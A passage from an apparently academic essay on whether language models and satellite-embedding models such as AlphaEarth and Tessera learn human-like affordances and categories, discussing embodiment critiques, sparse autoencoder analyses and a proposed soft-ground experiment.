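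For the other robots, a short description was enough to stop most such suggestions. The models often recognised that a robot with a pushing mechanism could push things, which suggests that they can adjust to a non-human body. They had more trouble when the description imposed a condition. One robot could lift an object only by getting underneath it, yet Claude and GPT-5 marked things lying on the ground as liftable. This was a narrow test, because only one object was in a position from which the robot could lift it, so almost any answer that included lifting was wrong. Another robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models also suggested cutting a screwdriver and a pot of paint.

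Scores were also higher for food, litter and sports equipment than for construction materials. This is stronger evidence of human influence, because photographs of people with food and footballs are much more common than photographs of robots with pipes.

None of this shows whether the models can place a shifted boundary accurately. To test that, researchers would have to show them objects just above and below a limit, such as the 81-millimetre mug that Yaseen and colleagues' narrow gripper could wrap and the 93-millimetre mug it could not. A model can apply the rule "no wider than 85 millimetres" only if it can estimate a mug's width from a photograph. A wrong answer could come from misjudging the width or from faulty reasoning about the gripper, and a list of actions doesn't show which.

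### Words for the senses and words for movement

People's knowledge of an action includes which part of the body performs it and what it feels like. In a 2025 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested language models for this knowledge by comparing several models' ratings of about 4,400 words with human ratings. Some ratings were of properties with no direct connection to the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others were of how much people experience the meaning through sight, hearing, touch, taste or smell, or by moving a particular part of the body.

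The models agreed with people most on properties unrelated to the senses, less on sensory properties and least on properties related to movement. Models also trained on images matched people more closely on visual properties. One would expect this pattern if words alone convey bodily experience poorly and training on sensory data can supply some of what is missing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite related work in which language models agreed well with people about colour, pitch and loudness but poorly about taste, smell and touch.

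These ratings measure something more general than affordances. A model could correctly rate "kick" as involving the foot but fail to predict whether a person could kick a particular boulder without getting hurt. It could also correctly predict that the boulder wouldn't move but give the word "kick" an unusual rating. Xu and colleagues' results therefore suggest where text provides little information, but they don't show which decisions about objects a model will get wrong.

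### The embodied critics and a reply

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think the main difference between models and animals would remain even if models did better on tests like these. Anthony Chemero, whose relational view of affordances was discussed earlier, argued in 2023 that language models differ from human minds because they are not embodied. A person has to eat, avoid injury and get along with others, so it matters to them whether a branch will hold their weight. A language model can describe the fall without being affected by it.

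In 2024, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann raised a different objection, about the data. They argued that claims about what language models understand rest on two assumptions, that a body of text could contain language completely and that the training data do contain all of its essential features. On their enactive view, language is something people do together, with gestures, timing, tone of voice and something at stake. A transcript leaves most of this out. If two people carry a sofa downstairs and one says "left a bit", the words get their meaning from the weight of the sofa and the narrowness of the landing, which a transcript would omit.

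Also in 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues compared generative AI with active inference, a theory in which animals continually predict their sensory input and act to bring it into line with what they need. In their account, understanding begins with purposeful action. An animal learns what a branch is for by predicting what will happen when it grabs one, and humans later build language on this. Pezzulo and colleagues call generative models passive because the models learn from data without controlling where the data come from. Engineers may then add pictures or robot control to a system first trained on language, whereas children learn to perceive and act before they learn to talk.

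Supporters of passive learning can reply that text and pictures record human action. Someone who writes that she stepped over a puddle has already compared the puddle with her stride, and the sentence preserves the result. A photograph of a worn stair tread shows the effect of thousands of successful steps. The body-size study and the verb maps from Flux suggest that models can extract some of these results. If so, a model doesn't need a body to learn human limits, just as most people know, without having tried, that humans cannot outrun horses.

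The reply works best for common actions with visible or much-discussed results. It is weaker for the force needed to open a jar, and for things too obvious to write down. It also works only for bodies that appear in the record. People have written very little about what a 50-centimetre cylinder with a scoop can do, so a model must infer this from the description and general knowledge of objects. The results of Jones and colleagues show how much it can miss.

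Much of the disagreement is about whether the models lack information or lack something that information cannot provide. Birhane and McGann's point about missing data can partly be tested by experiment. If recordings of gesture, force and touch brought models up to the human level on affordances, the remaining dispute would be about what counts as understanding. The improvements from adding pictures and affordance labels point in this direction but are incomplete. Perfect scores on every test described here would not refute Chemero's argument that nothing matters to a model, since the argument doesn't predict which questions the model will get wrong. For the same reason, it is little help in predicting which categories the model will contain.

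### Judging an affordance and acting on it

Nearly all of these tests measure judgements, such as whether people can sit on an object or where a hand would go. Perceiving an affordance in order to act is a different ability. Someone walking through a crowded doorway turns their shoulders at the right moment and adjusts as other people move, usually without being able to say how wide the gap is.

People with brain damage can sometimes act on an affordance that they cannot judge. In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described one such patient, known as DF, who could not report the angle of a slot in front of her or show it by turning a card in her hand. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle as she reached. Warren's stair climbers had both abilities, and their judgements by eye agreed with what their legs could do. That agreement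 is useful evidence about people, but it is not guaranteed in a model that has learned only to answer questions.

A model that answers well may still be of little use for guiding a movement. The models that Jones and colleagues tested took between three and ten seconds to respond to each picture, which is too slow for a robot approaching a rolling ball. Speed is partly an engineering problem. The deeper problem is that the answer "graspable" leaves out most of the information needed to control a gripper, such as where to close, how hard to squeeze and what to do if the object slips. Each of these depends on what happens during the movement, which a single photograph does not show.

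Experiments with robots test this second ability more directly. The robot arm that Assran and colleagues controlled with V-JEPA 2 could pick up cups, so the passively trained part of that system had kept enough detail to guide a movement. A language model might instead answer general questions about cups well but have too little detail about a particular cup. Researchers who want to know which human affordances a model has learned therefore need to give it both kinds of test, ideally with the same objects. In robot experiments, they should look for objects that a model correctly classifies as graspable but the gripper drops, because the cause could be in the model's features or in the commands that the robot derives from them.

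## What models trained on satellite data represent

Satellites record the Earth's surface in infrared light and radar echoes, neither of which people can see. Models trained on these recordings are therefore a good place to look for categories foreign to people. Some of these models turn a year of observations into an embedding for every 10-metre square of land, and ecologists and others use the embeddings in place of the original images. In 2026, several research groups examined what two of these models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, represent. The two models are useful to compare because AlphaEarth, unlike Tessera, learned partly from human categories.

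### What goes into AlphaEarth and Tessera

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Google and Google DeepMind that summarises each square in 64 numbers, called an embedding. Its inputs are optical images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, including infrared and thermal bands, and radar images from Sentinel-1. During training, small additional networks called decoders had to reconstruct these images from the embedding. They also had to reconstruct measurements the main network never received: a second kind of radar, laser (lidar) measurements of vegetation height, elevation, monthly climate records, and changes in gravity that show how much water the land is storing.

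Other training targets came from people, including a map of the United States that assigns land to 16 classes. The embedding of a place also had to match text about it, taken from Wikipedia articles with coordinates and from records of the species seen there. Human interests also affected where the data came from, since about 1.2 million of the 5.1 million candidate training sites came from a grid of places with such text, which tend to be places where many people live.

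Tessera, a model led from the University of Cambridge, used no label maps or text. As Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *TESSERA*, it looks at one square at a time and ignores the neighbouring squares. Its input is a year of readings in ten optical and infrared bands and two radar channels. For each square, the training procedure draws 40 optical readings and 40 radar readings at random, then makes a second, independent draw. The network converts each draw into a list of numbers, and training pushes the two lists to agree. The main part of the training objective is

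L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.005 Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across many squares, between number i from the first draw and number j from the second. The first term is zero when every number is perfectly correlated across the two draws, and the second is zero when no two numbers duplicate each other. The published embedding is 128 numbers from an earlier layer of the network.

This objective largely determines which differences Tessera discards. If a field is under water on a single date, that date will often appear in only one of the draws, so training tends to discourage the network from encoding the flood. The yearly growth and harvest of wheat appear in both draws, so the network can encode them. People still influence the result by choosing the sensors and masking out cloudy readings, although clouds might matter more than fields for flying an aircraft.

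| | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per square | 64 | 128 |
| Uses neighbouring squares | Yes | No |
| Main training task | Reconstruct many kinds of measurement | Produce the same numbers from different dates |
| Maps or text in training | Land-cover map, Wikipedia, species records | None |

If human labels were the main reason for human-like categories, Tessera should have more unfamiliar ones than AlphaEarth.

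### Splitting an embedding into features

A single number in an embedding can be hard to interpret. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) describe one such number in part of Iowa. The places where it was lowest were mostly corn, and the places where it was highest were mostly built-up land. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures by representing an embedding as a few active features out of many, so that researchers can inspect each feature on its own.

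Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on AlphaEarth and Tessera embeddings from 100,000 patches of land around the world. Each autoencoder has two steps:

z = S(We + b)

ê = Dz + c

The first step turns the embedding e into a list z of 1,024 activations, and S sets most of them to zero, leaving about 16 active on average. The second step adds up the corresponding directions in a dictionary, D, to produce ê, an approximation of e. Training adjusts D, W, b and c to minimise the squared difference between e and ê. Because so few features are active for each square, a feature reduces this error most when it specialises in something that occurs repeatedly.

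To find out what the features represented, Benson and colleagues compared them with 14 published maps. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups, such as forest, cropland, water, roads and valleys. They then scored each feature against each class by the probability that the feature is more active on a random square from the class than on a random square from elsewhere, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and the researchers counted 0.65 or more as a match. They also counted features that were reliably less active on a class than elsewhere.

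The 64 original numbers in AlphaEarth's embedding matched a median of 12 groups each. Of the 672 sparse features that did better than chance on at least one class, 80 per cent matched no group and 8 per cent matched exactly one. Someone might take the hundreds of unmatched features for concepts that people lack.

### The random-dictionary control

Benson and colleagues repeated the test with a dictionary of 1,024 random directions. They froze the dictionary and trained only the first step, which selects the directions used for each square. There is no reason to expect random directions to represent concepts that AlphaEarth has learned, yet 89 per cent of these features also matched at most one group, and about 76 per cent matched none.

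| | AlphaEarth, learned dictionary | AlphaEarth, random dictionary | Tessera, learned dictionary | Tessera, random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features matching at most one group | 88% | 89% | 93% | 97% |
| Variation in the embeddings left unexplained | 2.7% | 22% | 8.4% | 47% |

The scoring rule explains much of this. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of the squares in a class and nowhere else. If the square drawn from the class is one of these, the feature is more active there. Otherwise the two squares tie, which counts as half. The score is therefore

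p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

To reach 0.65, the feature has to be active on at least 30 per cent of the class. But with 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on only 1.6 per cent of all squares. A feature that was active on a fifth of the world's forest and nothing else would score 0.6. It would count as matching no group, although a forester might recognise it at once.

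Unmatched features are therefore not evidence of foreign categories. Some may be small parts of human categories, others may correspond to human concepts that the maps leave out, and many may mainly indicate a region of the world. Benson and colleagues found that the features contributing most to the AlphaEarth code follow the main directions of variation in the embeddings, which differ mostly between regions. They also identified three woody vegetation features, which were most active in tropical rainforest, dry savanna and northern conifer forest. Although these look like meaningful subdivisions, in a stricter test on forests the features' subdivisions agreed with vegetation and biome maps no better than random divisions into compact regions did.

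The learned dictionary does reconstruct the embeddings far more accurately than random directions, as the second row of the table shows for a closely related type of sparse autoencoder. Its directions therefore fit the way the embeddings vary, but that does not make each direction a category.

Slightly more of Tessera's features than AlphaEarth's matched at most one group, but this doesn't show that training without labels made them less human, because the random dictionaries used as a control differed in the same direction by even more. In a separate count with a lower threshold, AlphaEarth's features matched 146 map classes and Tessera's matched 117. The labels may have contributed to this difference, but so may AlphaEarth's use of neighbouring squares and its elevation and climate targets. Training two versions of AlphaEarth, with and without the maps and text, would isolate the effect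 of the labels on its features.

### Land cover, elevation and what remains

*NeurEO* (van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis, 2026) examined AlphaEarth without sparse autoencoders, using methods that neuroscientists use to work out what nerve cells respond to. It tried to predict embeddings from 100 places in the United Kingdom using elevation and the amounts of nine types of land cover. These ten variables explained an average of 46 per cent of the variation in the embeddings. The figure rose to 60 per cent for the combinations of AlphaEarth's numbers that correlated best with combinations of the ten variables.

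The remaining 40 per cent could include almost anything outside the ten variables, such as tree species, soil moisture or the age of a crop. It also includes any relationship too complicated for a weighted sum. Van der Plas and colleagues report that the remainder has more dimensions than the original embeddings, but their measure can rise without any new information. It is

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, D is 100/66, or about 1.5. Removing the largest leaves 1 and 1, and D rises to 2. Taking out the main effects of land cover will tend to have the same result, whether or not anything unfamiliar lies underneath.

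One of AlphaEarth's numbers distinguished the northern edges of woods from the southern edges. Ordinary land-cover maps do not make this distinction, but it is probably not foreign to human experience. In Britain the midday sun is in the south, so the northern edge of a wood is often in shade, and a person walking around the wood can feel the difference. The number also responded to water, which is another reason not to treat it as a category in itself.

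Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, looked directly for land-cover classes in AlphaEarth's 64 numbers. They ran over 130,000 experiments, each training a classifier to separate one of 11 classes, such as mangroves or snow, from all the others. They then ranked the numbers by usefulness and retrained the classifier on the best one, the best two and so on. Depending on the class, between 2 and 12 numbers were enough to reach 98 per cent of the performance obtained with all 64. They call numbers that matter for few classes specialists and those that matter for many generalists.

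These experiments are good evidence that human land-cover categories are easy to recover from AlphaEarth. They reveal less about what else the model represents, because every experiment began with a human category. The method would not reveal a new dimension unless it helped identify one of the 11 classes. AlphaEarth had also learned from a similar map of the United States, so the results do not show that these categories would emerge from sensor data alone.

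### A moving sensor and a model that cannot steer it

A satellite's view changes as it moves, but neither model controls the satellite's path. For Gibson, this would not prevent a learner from picking up invariants. Tessera's training loosely resembles a search for invariants, because it rewards the network for finding what readings of the same square from different sets of dates have in common. Gibson, however, was mainly interested in what stays constant as the observer moves.

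Affordances are harder to explain with Gibson's theory here, because there is no body to measure the surroundings against. The closest substitute for body scale is the area of ground each pixel covers, and at 10 metres a whole house can fit inside one pixel. Steps, seats and door handles are far too small to see. Many categories should therefore be missing, but the coarse resolution of the images explains their absence at least as well as the lack of a body does.

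AlphaEarth's training comes fairly close to sensorimotor theory. Its decoders receive the embedding and information about how each measurement was made, such as the time and, for radar, the satellite's direction of travel. A decoder therefore predicts a reading from the state of the ground and the position of the sensor. This has the same form as Mossio and Taraborelli's formula, S = φb(φa(M), E), with the embedding in place of the environment E. Brown and colleagues gave the decoders this information so that the embedding could describe the ground and leave out the circumstances of measurement. In principle, such a decoder can learn how a radar reading would change if the satellite had passed in a different direction.

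O'Regan and Noë could still deny that AlphaEarth perceives anything, because it explores nothing. The published embeddings also do not include the decoders. Calling the result perception would not change which categories the model contains, but the lack of control might. Most of the large changes in the recordings, such as the change from summer to winter, are not caused by the satellite. It cannot cancel them by moving, whereas the agent in a world of sounds can cancel a change of pitch by retuning itself. A latent action model might well wrongly represent the change of seasons as its main action.

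### Whose actions the satellites record

People act on the land in these recordings by ploughing fields, irrigating crops, felling trees and putting up buildings, usually with machines. A passive model's action-relative categories should therefore depend more on what tractors, pumps and excavators can do than on what human hands and legs can do. Some of them could be foreign categories by definition, even if every farmer knows them.

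A tractor can get stuck in ground that a person can walk across. Fields firm enough for a tractor are more likely to be ploughed, so distinguishing them from softer ground can help a model predict what a field will look like later. Part of AlphaEarth's training involves this kind of prediction. A copy of the network receives only the first half of the year's images and is trained to match the embedding that the full network computes for the second half. Distinguishing firm from soft ground before ploughing would help Tessera less, because its readings cover the whole year, including any ploughing.

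The clearest evidence that human activity shows up in the embeddings comes from Young and Keshav, who trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each region. Cornfields made up 91 per cent of the squares where their corn feature was active, compared with 45 per cent of the whole area. In fields that switched from corn to soy the following year, the share of squares where the feature was active fell from 82 to 5 per cent. The feature therefore tracks what the farmer planted and does not simply mark places where corn usually grows.

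Young and Keshav looked for features linked to events such as fires by selecting those that distinguished burned from unburned land after a fire but not before it. For California's 2021 Dixie Fire, 32 of 1,024 features met this criterion. Removing them reduced a simple classifier's accuracy at finding burned land by 19 percentage points, while removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. In a wider test on fires, logging, landslides and other disturbances across six continents, features chosen using some events could be used to date 85 per cent of the remaining events correctly. Random sets of features did worse in every setting. The random sets came from the same learned dictionary, so they are a different control from Benson and colleagues' random directions and do not show that a learned dictionary was necessary.

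The features recorded how severe a disturbance was but not its cause. Low-intensity fires that people had set to manage woodland activated the wildfire features only weakly, because they do less damage. The features for logging, storms and bark beetles largely overlapped, because all three remove the tree canopy. The embeddings evidently group disturbances by what happened to the surface, so a category can track human activity without representing it as an action.

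A record of past activity is also different from an affordance, which exists before anyone acts on it. A forest on gentle ground near a road can be logged by machine years before anyone logs it. Young and Keshav's screen excludes features that already distinguish the affected land before the event, so it would reject a feature that marked such forests. They also searched for early warning signs, meaning features that became more distinct in the years before a disturbance, and found no reliable effect. That search could also miss a feature that had marked suitable forests all along.

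### Whether different sensors lead to the same representation

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data are converging on much the same representation as they become larger and more capable. If so, foreign sensors may matter less than the theories suggest. One way to test for convergence is to find an item's nearest neighbours in each of two models and count how many are the same. The more neighbours match, the more similarly the two models organise the items around it. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different sensors can carry different information, which would limit how far models could converge.

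Astronomy is a useful test because telescopes record galaxies in very different ways. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) compared models on galaxy images from several telescopes and on spectra, which show how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Larger models generally agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours. The following year, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that making networks larger can raise similarity scores even without convergence. After they corrected for this, the evidence that whole representations were converging largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained.

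AlphaEarth and Tessera were trained on largely the same satellite observations, but their embeddings differ. Young and Keshav could use Tessera's embeddings, but not AlphaEarth's, to detect small fires after which vegetation recovered quickly, while AlphaEarth's separated corn from soy more clearly. They suggest this may be because the two training methods handle time differently. Leaving out a sensor, however, sometimes makes little difference. When Jaffer and colleagues trained Tessera without radar, its score on identifying Austrian crops fell only from 77.3 to 74.2. These crops were already easy to distinguish by their reflected light, so radar may still help with categories based on moisture or on what lies under the leaves.

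Even if two models represented the same inputs as neighbours, that would not settle whether their categories are foreign. Both could represent two muddy fields as similar but differ in which fields they classify as too soft for a tractor.

### An experiment with soft ground

The tractor example suggests how researchers could look for an action-relative category in a satellite model. Tessera would suit this better because it was trained without label maps or text, and its code is public. Suppose a loaded tractor sinks in ground that supports less than 100 kilopascals of pressure, while a person can cross ground that supports only 60. The researchers would measure the firmness of many plots that stay soft or firm all year. They would use only plots that nobody has ploughed or driven on, because the embedding of a ploughed field could simply reflect the ploughing.

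The researchers would then compare pairs of plots that differ in firmness by 10 kilopascals but have similar vegetation, slope and climate. If Tessera represents firmness only as a smooth scale, its representations of plots at 95 and 105 should differ about as much as those of plots at 75 and 85 or at 115 and 125. If it has a category for ground a tractor can cross, the representations of the pair on either side of 100 should differ more. The researchers could choose the features that show this jump in one country and test them in another, using a random dictionary and random sets of learned features as controls.

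A jump at 100 could also have a natural cause, such as a change from peat to clay. The researchers could test this by retraining Tessera on land where the soils are just as varied but no tractors operate. If the jump disappeared, the category probably came from the tractors in the original data, and if it remained, the boundary probably came from the soil. They could also look for a jump at the limit of a lighter machine that is absent from the training data. They should not find one there unless the soil also changes at that point.

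Tessera's original training took about 6,200 hours of processor time, so a well-equipped laboratory could retrain it. The ground measurements would be harder to get. Drivers' records would include few failures, so someone would have to test the soft plots with a probe or deliberately drive a tractor onto them.
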